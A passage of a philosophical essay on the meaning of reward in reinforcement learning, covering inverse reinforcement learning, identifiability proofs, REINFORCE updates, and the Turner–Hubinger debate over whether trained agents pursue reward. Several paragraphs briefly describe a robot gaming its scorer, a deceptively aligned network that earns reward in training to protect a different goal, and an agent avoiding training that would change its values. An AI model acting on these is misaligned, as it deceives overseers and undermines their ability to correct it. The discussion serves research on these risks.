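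Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) fitted a reward function to the behaviour of roundworms in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. They raised the worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. Their model describes a worm's state by the temperature and how fast it is changing, and assumes that the worm weighs rewards against the effort of changing course. For well-fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C, while starved worms moved away from that temperature. The researchers also identified two ways of moving in the well-fed worms, one towards 20°C and one along a line of constant temperature.

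The team then checked the result. A model that included the rate of temperature change predicted the worms' next states better than one with temperature alone. Simulated worms gathered near 20°C, as the real ones had, and random wandering could not account for the two ways of moving. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) let the rewards change over time. They found that mice switched between a few objectives while hunting crickets, and that the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed as they learned. These models predicted actions that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

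Researchers use models of this kind as descriptions, although neuroscientists often call them "normative", which sounds prescriptive. *The Curious U* explains the usage: theorists state a problem that a mind faces, then derive how an ideal agent should solve it. *Development and necessary norms of reasoning* calls a normative model a "prescriptive description". The models do contain a norm, but it is an instrumental one. If a bird needs to gather berries as fast as possible, it should leave a bush once the berries become scarce enough. Researchers can work out when that is and check whether birds leave at about that point. If the birds stay longer, the researchers reconsider the goal they assumed, the bird's limitations, or the whole model, rather than faulting the birds.

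This gives researchers a lot of freedom, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some goal. *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* criticises the field's reliance on optimality models and doubts that animals optimise at all.

### Working backwards from a policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave inverse reinforcement learning its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning is a way to find the best policy for a given reward function. Ng and Russell instead started with a policy and looked for the reward functions that would make it the best. They thought the method might reveal what reward a natural system is optimising.

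In the simplest case, reward depends only on the state the agent is in. The observer takes a candidate reward function and calculates the value V of every state under the observed policy. The candidate passes if, in every state, no other action would lead on average to states of higher value. Writing a₁ for the observed action and a for any alternative, the condition is

E[V(s′) | s, a₁] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a]

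The reward for being in s itself drops out, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. Expressing the values in terms of the rewards gives Ng and Russell's version:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action and the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state.

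A robot always goes to the kitchen and stays there, although each action could take it to the office instead. If each step in the kitchen earns a reward of k and each step in the office earns f, the kitchen has the value V(K) = k/(1 − γ). The office has the value V(O) = f + γV(K), because the robot leaves it at once. The robot's behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when V(K) ≥ V(O), which simplifies to k ≥ f. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the office meet this condition, and so do rewards of 100 and 99.

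Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit the robot's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour in any environment, because no action earns more than any other. The claim that the robot maximises some reward is therefore true whatever the robot does.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the observed action beats its alternatives by a wide margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin comes from setting k at 1 and f at −1. But the conclusion that the robot dislikes the office comes from this rule for choosing between candidates, not from anything in the robot's behaviour. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used prior knowledge and the observed actions to calculate a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one.

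Perfect optimality is also too strict, since a single slip rules out the true reward function. Most later work assumes that agents are noisily rational. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The probability of an action then grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better ones. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large, it almost always chooses the best action.

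Under this model, a reward of zero everywhere no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts that the agent chooses at random. An observer can also estimate how strongly an agent prefers one action to another by counting how often it takes the worse one. With β at 1, an agent choosing between two actions takes the better one 73% of the time if its value is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if its value is higher by 2. But the observer has to know β, because a difference of 1 with β at 2 also gives 88%.

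### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with the right model of choice and unlimited data, an observer can't always tell which reward function an agent has. The reason is Ng's method for adding bread crumbs, known as potential shaping. With Φ set to 0 wherever the task ends, the new reward function is:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the rubbish robot does a job in two steps, picking up a can and then dropping it in the bin, and gets a reward of 1 for the drop. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 0 at the start, 1 when the robot is holding the can, and 0 when the job is done.

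| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the can | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Dropping it in the bin | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Return from the start | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 |

Optimal behaviour is the same under both functions. Suppose the robot could pause for one step while holding the can. Pausing lowers its return from 1 to 0.9 under the original function, because the reward comes later, and from 0 to −0.1 under the shaped function. The loss is 0.1 in both cases, so a perfectly rational robot never pauses, and a noisily rational one pauses equally often under either function.

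Someone who read the original function would think the robot cares about getting cans into the bin and picks them up only for that purpose, while someone who read the shaped one would think it cares about picking cans up and gets nothing from binning them. Watching the robot do this job couldn't show which reader was right. The reward for a single step doesn't measure how good that step is. Behaviour can reveal how much return the agent would lose by choosing one action over another.

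The same problem affects the distinction between reward and value in living minds. Shaping can move the reward from drinking coffee to grinding the beans without changing anything the coffee drinker does. The distinction therefore needs evidence other than behaviour. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, points to the match between dopamine firing and temporal-difference learning.

Chance adds a further ambiguity. Suppose the robot throws a can at the bin from across the room, half its throws go in, and the job ends either way. A throw is worth 0.5 whether the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss or the reverse, so the robot behaves identically under both rewards.

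In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that two reward functions produce the same policy in a noisily rational agent with known β exactly when they differ only by shaping and by moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action. Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less about the reward function, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

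Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the observer's goal. All the reward functions that fit a noisily rational agent's behaviour rank policies in the same order in the environment where the observer watched the agent, so any of them can be used to train an imitator there. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an imitator can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, without recovering that function.

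One of the main reasons to learn a reward function, rather than copy the policy, is to use it somewhere new. In a room where nine throws in ten go in, a throw is worth 0.9 if hits are rewarded and 0.1 if misses are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a reward fitted using the standard models of choice is not guaranteed to carry over to an environment that works even slightly differently. Nor is it guaranteed to carry over to a slightly different discount, except in environments where actions have no effect.

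An observer can, however, use such differences to narrow down the candidates. Suppose the robot could skip the can and immediately bin a nearby wrapper for a reward of 0.6. With γ at 0.9, it chooses the can under both the original and the shaped function, since the can is worth 0.9. With γ at 0.5, the can is worth only 0.5 under the original function but still 0.9 under the shaped one, so the robot takes the wrapper if it has the original function and the can if it has the shaped one.

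In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general result of this kind for agents that trade some reward for more varied behaviour. An observer who sees how such an agent behaves with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when two environments aren't enough. If shaping the original reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second produces the same new reward function, the observer can't tell that function from the original.

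### The anti-rational robot

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent's rewards determine its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and carelessness. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

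For every planner p, there is an opposite planner −p that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If the reward function is also negative, the two changes cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

So a robot that wants cans in the bin and plans well behaves exactly like a robot that wants cans on the floor and plans as badly as possible. Watching them in more environments doesn't help tell them apart, because they behave alike in all of them. Stranger pairs of reward function and planner also fit the behaviour. The reward could be zero everywhere, with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Or the planner could simply choose the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for each action the agent takes and 0 for every other action.

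When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates each pair. On this measure, the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one, because it takes only two extra minus signs. The stranger pairs are among the simplest, since they are little more than the policy in another form.

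A realistic pair of planner and reward function needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product, and somebody would have to decide that the effect is a bias rather than a taste.

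Simplicity fails to choose between R and −R because the minus signs cancel, whatever one thinks about human nature, and add little to the length of a program in any ordinary programming language. This holds even if realistic pairs are no more complex than the strange ones. The claim that they are more complex is the weaker part of the case against simplicity. It is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments, for example that people disagree about which choices are rational and that some change their minds when a researcher argues with them.

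Armstrong and Mindermann call the problem an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". But "She wants cans in the bin" is also a claim about how things are, and the difficulty is that a rival claim fits the evidence equally well. The planner does involve an "ought", because to call one of her actions a mistake, the observer needs a standard for what she should have done given what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

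Predicting the robot's actions does not require knowing whether it is rational or anti-rational, since both pairs of planner and reward function predict the same actions. The difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to help the robot or to treat behaviour as evidence of a designer's wishes. A helper's regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes this regret at least half the worst possible.

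We can exclude the anti-rational planner by assuming only that agents are more likely to choose what is better by their own standards. Dennett's stance already includes this assumption, because it involves predicting the chess computer's moves from what a rational player would do. Few people would reject the assumption in ordinary life, but it does not come from the behaviour it is used to interpret, and researchers' formulas rely on much stronger assumptions.

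### When a fitted reward is informative

Some errors in these assumptions do little damage. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error, while noisy rationality tolerates many kinds. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can still recover the right optimal policy as long as the agent takes the best action most often in every state, even if its choices otherwise follow a different pattern. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount. Suppose a robot with γ at 0.5 gets 0.6 for the wrapper now or 1 for binning the can one step later. The can is worth only 0.5 to it now, so it takes the wrapper. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 will wrongly conclude that the wrapper earns at least 0.9, because they underestimate how heavily the robot discounts later rewards.

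This could easily happen with people. Most models assume that people discount rewards at the same rate however long the delay, but behavioural research cited by Skalse and Abate suggests that the rate falls as the delay gets longer.

A reward function fitted to an agent's behaviour is uninformative if any other behaviour could have been fitted the same way. The clearest case is the function that gives 1 for whatever the agent did, which only restates the record and predicts nothing about situations the agent hasn't met. A reward of one point per can is much shorter than a record of the robot's movements, and it could turn out to be wrong, because it implies that the robot will go round a chair to reach a can and leave a newspaper where it is.

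The worm and mouse models pass this test, since both predicted behaviour beyond the data used to fit them. However, predicting more data from the same setting can't show that the fitted rewards are the animal's own, because shaped versions of those rewards could have predicted the same behaviour. Changing the setting is more revealing. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) propose inferring a reward function from the responses of a network of neurons, then using it to predict how the network should adapt when its surroundings or structure change.

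*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. The identifiability results support the weaker claim that observers must make assumptions that affect the answer. Once an observer has stated those assumptions, experiments can still refute particular reward functions. If the robot keeps passing newspapers on its way to cans, "one point per newspaper" is a bad description under any assumptions people would seriously defend.

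An observer of a trained robot may also be able to look up the reward function that the designer used. Alice's function gives a point for paper as well as cans, so an observer who took it as a description of the robot would wrongly predict that the robot picks up newspapers.

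## The view that reward is only a cause of learning

Whenever a can landed in the bin during training, Alice's reward function produced a 1, and the learning algorithm used that 1 to change the robot's parameters. On the causal view, a reward only causes such changes. It doesn't describe the robot's goal or prescribe what the robot should do.

### Optimised by reward or optimising for it

This view rests on a distinction Vladimir Mikulik set out in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) between being optimised for reward and optimising for it. Evolution optimised people for replication, and some human goals, such as starting a family, come close to that. But Mikulik points out that far more people would donate sperm or eggs if they cared about replication itself.

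His main example is an agent rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, which is always a red door during training. After training ends, the researchers move the agent to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might still go to the door, break down and walk into walls, or find its way skilfully to the red objects. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things could have earned exactly the same rewards in training, so the rewards don't determine which of the two the researchers have built.

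Mikulik also argues from the timing of reward. The policy picks each action without using the reward, which the algorithm uses only between actions, to adjust the policy. He concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, since "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". Taken literally, this is too strong. People can pursue posthumous fame because they can think about it, even though they will never have access to it. A policy could likewise contain a representation of reward and act on it. Mikulik allows for this when he says that one can at best hope the policy's objective represents the reward accurately. His argument does establish that a policy needs some such representation before it can pursue reward, and the timing of the updates doesn't guarantee one.

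Mikulik was adapting a longer paper he had co-written, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls what a system is optimised to do its "purpose" and what the system itself optimises for, if anything, its "goal". It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure, which its behaviour may not reveal.

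In 2022, Alexander Turner went further than Mikulik, who had treated reward as an objective that the agent might or might not come to share. Turner denied that reward is best thought of as an objective at all. He suggested replacing the word "reward", which makes people think of something pleasant, with "cognition-updater". On his account, when someone eats a slice of pizza, the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the slice, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

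### What one reward does to a policy

The policy-gradient method shows the mechanism most plainly, because it can adjust the policy directly, without estimating values first. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented a family of such algorithms under the name REINFORCE. After the agent takes action a in state s, the algorithm changes each parameter θ of the policy by

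Δθ = α(r − b) × ∂ ln π(a | s)/∂θ

Here r is the reward, α is the step size, and b is a baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. The last factor measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the log probability of the action the agent just took.

Suppose the rubbish robot comes to the end of a corridor and can turn left or right. A single parameter θ, called a logit, controls the choice, and the probability of turning left is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At first θ is 0, so each turn has a probability of 0.5. The robot turns left and receives a reward of 1. For a left turn the last factor equals 1 − p, so with α at 0.1 and no baseline,

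Δθ = 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05

The logit is now 0.05 and p is about 0.5125. The robot has become slightly more likely to turn left at that spot, and the reward has no other effect.

Now suppose that a right turn would have earned 100. The update is the same, because the formula doesn't include the reward for the action not taken. An instruction would have specified which way to turn, but the reward of 1 is only a score for the turn the robot took, and it doesn't even show whether that turn was the better one. If the robot had happened to turn right, θ would have fallen by 5, and the probability of turning right would have risen to more than 99%.

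Williams proved that the average update, taken over everything the robot might have done, nevertheless points towards higher expected reward. Half the time θ rises by 0.05 and half the time it falls by 5, so the average change is −2.475, which strongly favours turning right. Williams calls maximising expected reward the objective of the learning system. He also notes that the system must search for the maximum without being given the function.

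When a single reward arrives at the end of a long episode, REINFORCE applies it to every choice in the episode. If the robot spun in a circle on its way to the bin, it becomes more likely to spin as well as to drop the can. The effects on useless choices tend to cancel out only over many episodes, some with spinning and some without.

Adding a constant to every reward makes the mechanism look even stranger. In this example, a left turn earns 1 and a right turn earns 0, and we then add 10 to both rewards. The table shows the change in θ from its starting value of 0.

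| | If the robot turns left | If the robot turns right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1 and 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.025 |
| Rewards of 11 and 10 | +0.55 | −0.5 | +0.025 |
| Rewards of 11 and 10, baseline of 10.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the general result that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action, and affects only how widely the updates vary. It can, however, reverse the direction of a single update. Without a baseline, a reward of 10 for turning right makes the robot more likely to turn right again, even though left is better. With a baseline of 10.5, the same reward makes a right turn less likely.

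So the effect of a reward depends on the algorithm that receives it, as one would expect on the causal view. But people who think that reward specifies a purpose can accept this too. On Abel and Ho's account, a reward function is a notation for preferences between policies, and adding 10 to the reward for each turn leaves the preference for left unchanged. Adding a constant does matter when behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Sutton and Barto's maze robot gets −1 for every step until it escapes. If 2 were added to each reward, it would get +1 per step and so collect more reward by staying inside.

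Strictly speaking, reward doesn't always cause learning. If the baseline equals the reward, the parameters θ don't change. Something similar happens in the brain. Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected drop of juice, but once a light reliably predicts the juice, many of them respond to the light instead. A dopamine signal can also cause learning when nothing good has happened. In 2009, researchers used pulses of light to trigger bursts in mice's dopamine neurons while the mice were on one side of a chamber, and the mice came to prefer that side.

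### Two claims about goals

Turner makes two conceptual claims, which need different support. The first is that the definition of reinforcement learning does not make reward the agent's goal. Textbooks often define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, and readers easily conclude that a trained agent must want reward. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimiser" only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The rubbish robot would qualify if it would rather trip the sensor in the lid with an empty gripper than bin a can while the sensor is switched off. A robot might or might not do this, so no definition can settle whether it is a reward optimiser.

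This claim is hard to dispute. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a machine out of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses, with one box for each position in the game. Each box held beads whose colours stood for moves, and the operator chose a move by drawing a bead at random. After each game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play or removed some, depending on the result. The machine improved, and explaining this doesn't require supposing that a matchbox wants beads. If reward were the goal by definition, even the agent that walks into walls in the blue-door maze would be pursuing reward.

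Pursuing reward is also harder to define than it seems. "The robot wants reward" could mean that it cares about the state of the sensor, the number in a particular part of the computer's memory, or the result that the function would give if somebody ran it correctly. This ambiguity would remain even if Turner were wrong to forecast that ordinary training will not produce reward optimisers, a forecast he held less firmly by 2025.

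The other conceptual claim is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. According to Turner, a reward function sets a schedule of reinforcement, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes, and designers should judge a reward function by the agent it produces. He cites reward shaping, where a robot may get a reward for picking up a can even though nobody wants the can picked up for its own sake.

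Turner makes a related complaint about people who call a loss function "aligned with" a goal such as writing good novels. (A loss is a score that training lowers instead of raising.) They could mean that a system can reach a low loss only by writing a good novel. They could mean that, in a mathematical idealisation, only text from good novels gets the lowest loss. Or they could mean that training a particular network with this loss, on particular data, produces a system that writes good novels when asked. The last claim is a prediction about cause and effect, and it could be true of a loss function even if the other two are false.

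Turner's second claim is false if it is about what reward functions can express. Bowling's theorem shows that a reward function can represent a designer's preferences whenever they satisfy the five axioms, and +1 for winning at chess clearly represents the goal of winning. The claim is more plausible if it is about the function's role in training. A chess program that starts from random moves may learn faster from some other set of rewards than from +1 for a win. If the most effective training signal differs from the most accurate statement of the goal, a designer who chooses the more effective signal has not written down the goal.

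### Exploration, selection and evolution

Theorems show that reinforcement learning converges on an optimal policy under certain conditions, and many people have thought that this mathematics guarantees agents that maximise reward. In value iteration, a program that already knows how its environment works keeps updating its estimate of each state's value from the estimates for neighbouring states, so a large reward anywhere eventually raises the estimates for distant states that lead to it. Turner observes that if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent that followed these estimates would set off to get it. Most people don't do this, and a robot that had never encountered the drug wouldn't either. For agents that learn from experience, the theorems typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which a real robot could not do safely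 because those actions would include driving down the stairs.

This removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that agents will fail to maximise reward. The argument is also weaker for simulated robots, which can fall down the stairs a million times without damage. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a more serious difficulty. Incomplete exploration leads an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two coincide almost perfectly in the situations it does explore, and in practice they seldom do. If the person who scores the rubbish robot can't see under the desk, the robot may earn points by pushing paper there, without any unusual exploration.

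Turner and his critics also disagreed about an agent that can foresee its own training. Suppose past rewards of 1 have given an agent a liking for raspberries, and a blueberry with a reward of 100 lies at the end of a maze. Turner argued that the agent might avoid the blueberry because it could predict that eating it would make it seek blueberries and so collect fewer raspberries. People avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons. One critic replied that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward of 100, and that existing planning programs would go to the blueberry. The outcome depends on how the agent ranks its plans. It will take the blueberry if it ranks them by predicted reward, but it may not if it ranks them by what it has learned to value and only raspberries have shaped those values so far.

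Even without a theorem, one might expect training to produce agents that pursue reward, because training keeps whatever earns more of it. Turner answered that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that accompanies it. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the exit, and the exit is the only red thing in the maze, then training selects just as strongly for reaching exits and for reaching red things. This answer holds as long as reward and the things that accompany it always occur together. Once some episodes reward the agent for something other than the exit, an agent that pursues the reward itself will outscore one that pursues exits. Christiano considered a higher score a strong reason to expect training to find one policy instead of another. Turner agreed that it might be a reason, but said that this argument left out the causal steps by which training would find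 that policy.

Evolution is the standard counterexample to the claim that selecting for a quantity always yields agents that pursue it. It selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception.

Evolution is much weaker evidence about what trained networks will do. Hubinger and colleagues use the same comparison but write, "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". Christiano pointed out that many people do want thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would probably strengthen this desire. The comparison also mixes two processes. Evolution works on genes over many generations, while the reward signals in a brain work within one lifetime and respond to food and company, not to the number of a person's descendants.

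### Agents that plan for reward

Some agents pursue reward because their designers built them to. A clear example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It rules out environments that conflict with its experience, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, because it would need unlimited computing power. In reply to Turner, Evan Hubinger argued that anyone who had such an agent could build a reward maximiser just by supplying a reward.

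Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward but doubts that training real systems leads towards anything like it. AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that reward can never be a goal. Unlike with the robot in the corridor, no algorithm uses rewards to strengthen AIXI's habits. AIXI uses past rewards as evidence to predict future ones, and the formula for choosing its actions explicitly includes reward.

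More practical systems have a similar structure. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and favours those that lead to positions its network rates as likely wins. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Here the reward model is a criterion for choosing between answers and nothing learns from its scores, so the claim that reward is only a cause of learning is wrong in this case.

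Turner's argument was mainly about model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm has no explicit model of the environment to plan with. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that the argument fails even for this kind of training, because it can produce a policy that does its own planning. In his example, one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. A simple network without memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever, which gives the reward of 1. If the researchers stop the training and swap the rewards, the network keeps pulling the left lever forever.

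Gwern then considers a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other one without any change to its parameters. Gwern thinks it has learned to estimate how likely a swap is and to maximise reward accordingly, even though REINFORCE itself contains no model of levers or swaps. He compares this to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can. Hubinger and colleagues had already described the possibility that a learning algorithm could find a network that is itself an optimiser.

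The example shows that we can't infer what an algorithm's products can do from how the algorithm works, but it is less clear whether the network pursues reward. To learn to switch, the network must be able to observe its rewards and must have experienced swaps in training, so that neither "pull left" nor "pull right" was rewarded for long. Under those conditions, following the reward is the best policy. But a short rule such as "change levers after five failures" would produce much the same behaviour, and Gwern notes that a rule of about that length could replace the network. The game also offers no choice between reward and a completed task, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task. By Turner's test, then, the network's behaviour doesn't show what it is pursuing.

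Another critic argued that researchers want high scores, so they try many algorithms and keep the ones whose policies earn the most. Researchers therefore select for high reward, even if no single update has a goal. The critic expected a maze agent trained with Dreamer, an algorithm whose developers wanted good results in many domains, to behave more like a reward maximiser than agents trained with less ambitious methods.

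This is a good reason to expect policies that score well. But Dreamer trains a new policy for each domain on a single reward function, so each policy could still pursue something that merely accompanies the reward. Researchers would select more strongly for reward-tracking if they kept single systems that succeed under many reward functions without further training. No single habit would earn points under all of those functions, just as no single lever did in Gwern's game.

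### A dispute about the word "objective"

Some of Mikulik's co-authors thought that Turner had repeated what they had already published. Hubinger and colleagues had written that an agent's output no longer depends on the training objective once training is over, and that the objective inside the agent is whichever one produced good performance. One of the co-authors asked Turner to compare the claim that reward is an objective function that affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations in the network with the claim that reward is not an objective function but affects behaviour in the same way. The co-author could see no difference in what the two claims implied about the network.

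The co-author was right about the mechanism, since someone who accepts either statement will predict the same update at the end of the corridor. Turner replied that people who call reward the "base objective", as Hubinger and colleagues do, tend to ask what training selects for and seldom ask which computations each reward would strengthen. The co-author answered that this kind of reinforcement was central to the paper's account of deception, in which a network earns high reward during training to protect a different goal. Turner later reread *Utility ≠ Reward* and conceded that at least some people had understood the point before him.

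The older usage has some justification. Hubinger observed that designers often structure reward functions as objectives, giving more reward to the states they prefer. Calling the function an objective describes what the designers were trying to do with it and makes it possible to say that training fell short. The division of alignment into "outer" and "inner" problems depends on this way of speaking. The word becomes misleading when people assume the designers' objective is also the agent's.

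### Prescribing by means of a cause

Even if reward affects the robot only by changing its parameters, someone may still be using it to prescribe behavior, because people often prescribe behavior by causing it. A dog trainer who wants a dog to sit, for example, gives it biscuits for sitting. The biscuits work even if the dog doesn't understand the trainer's rule, and a dog that stays on its feet is still breaking that rule. The causal view correctly describes how reward affects the learner, but it leaves out what the trainer, or Alice, is using the reward for.

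*Utility ≠ Reward* suggests this way of thinking. Mikulik says he is drawn to focusing on the goal a system ends up with and treating everything else as levers that influence it. Somebody has to use those levers, and that person has an idea of what the system should do.

Still, using a reward to prescribe behavior doesn't make the reward a statement of what is prescribed. Early on, the trainer may give a biscuit whenever the dog bends its back legs. Anyone who took the biscuits as a statement of her rule would think she wanted bent legs. A reward function can likewise fail to state the designer's purpose while serving it very well. In other cases, the same numbers both cause learning and state the purpose. A designer can use the results of chess games to update the program that played them, and later use the same results to judge which of two finished programs is better.

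To find out how Alice is using her function, we could offer her two trained robots, one with a higher score and one that she thinks cleans better. If she takes the one with the higher score, the function is her standard. If she takes the better cleaner and rewrites the function, she meant it to describe what she wanted and has found a mistake in it. If she takes the better cleaner but leaves the function alone because it trained a good robot, she was using it only as a cause of learning.

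## The view that reward is evidence about an unstated goal

Alice can rewrite her reward function because she treats it as a fallible description of what she wants, but a robot that takes the function as the definition of success can't. On the evidential view, an agent can share Alice's attitude and treat rewards as evidence about a goal rather than as its definition. Similarly, a shopper who treats his wife's list as evidence of what she wants might buy milk even though she forgot to list it.

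The textbook reading of reward is constitutive, meaning that the reward itself is what counts as good for the agent. In temporal-difference learning, the value function estimates the discounted sum of the rewards the agent receives, so a reward of 1 for an empty gripper is worth 1. On an evidential reading, the 1 only indicates that something good has happened and, like a thermometer reading, it can be wrong.

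### The puzzle of reward

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people. He thinks an answer must meet two demands. Reward must supply the signals that update a person's estimates of value, so those signals must be simple enough to be innate. Reward must also be what the person is ultimately trying to get.

The nativist answer is that reward consists of the signals that a few stimuli, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm, trigger innately. A $20 note has value only because it predicts such signals. These signals are simple enough to drive learning, but they make a strange goal. Science and love would matter only as ways of getting more of them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly. Yet people regard compulsive doomscrolling as a problem, and they can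 resist it when they reflect on it.

The goal-based answer, which de Font-Reaulx associates with Juechems and Summerfield among others, identifies reward with achieving what a person wants for its own sake, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture or seeing their children flourish. People do pursue such goals, but they have to acquire them first. If acquiring a goal is a kind of learning, it needs a target, which the goal was supposed to supply. A proof in number theory also has so little in common with food that it is hard to see how both could play the same role in learning. A defender could stop the regress by saying that a few goals, such as staying hydrated, are innate and the rest develop from them. But the defender would then have to explain, as the nativist does, how thirst and hunger lead anyone to care about number theory.

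De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind optimises for a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that innate signals update its estimate of that quantity. He compares this to depth perception. Light from an object produces a signal in the retina, and the signal updates an estimate of the object's distance, not of anything about the retina. In the same way, a reward signal updates an estimate of value without being what the estimate is about.

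In his formal model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each step. After each step, the agent receives an observation o, whose probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ) depends on θ, and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ. It then estimates the value of a state by averaging over the values of θ it still considers possible. The ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the reward signal equals the basic value.

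The agent doesn't have to be Bayesian. It can feed o into the temporal-difference rule in place of the reward. With θ* as the true parameter, one sufficient condition for its estimates to converge on the true values, in settings small enough to keep a separate estimate for each state, is that the signal is right on average for every step:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

If putting a can in the bin is worth 1 and the sensor in the lid sends 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the errors average out over many readings. But in de Font-Reaulx's own example of failure, the true goal is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. Every sweet snack gives a reading that is too high, so more experience makes the estimate settle on the wrong value.

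The temporal-difference version uses exactly the same update as an ordinary agent, so nobody could tell from the arithmetic whether the signal is evidence of the goal or the goal itself. The evidential reading makes a practical difference only if the agent can treat a signal as wrong, for instance by giving it less weight after learning where it came from. People seem able to do something like this. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less, without tasting it.

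### Evidence about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell defend a similar view of human rewards in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. People often say that they thought they wanted something, tried it and were disappointed. Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks literally, as reports of mistaken beliefs about one's own values. Correcting such beliefs differs from the learning described in the previous section, where a policy can change without representing anything.

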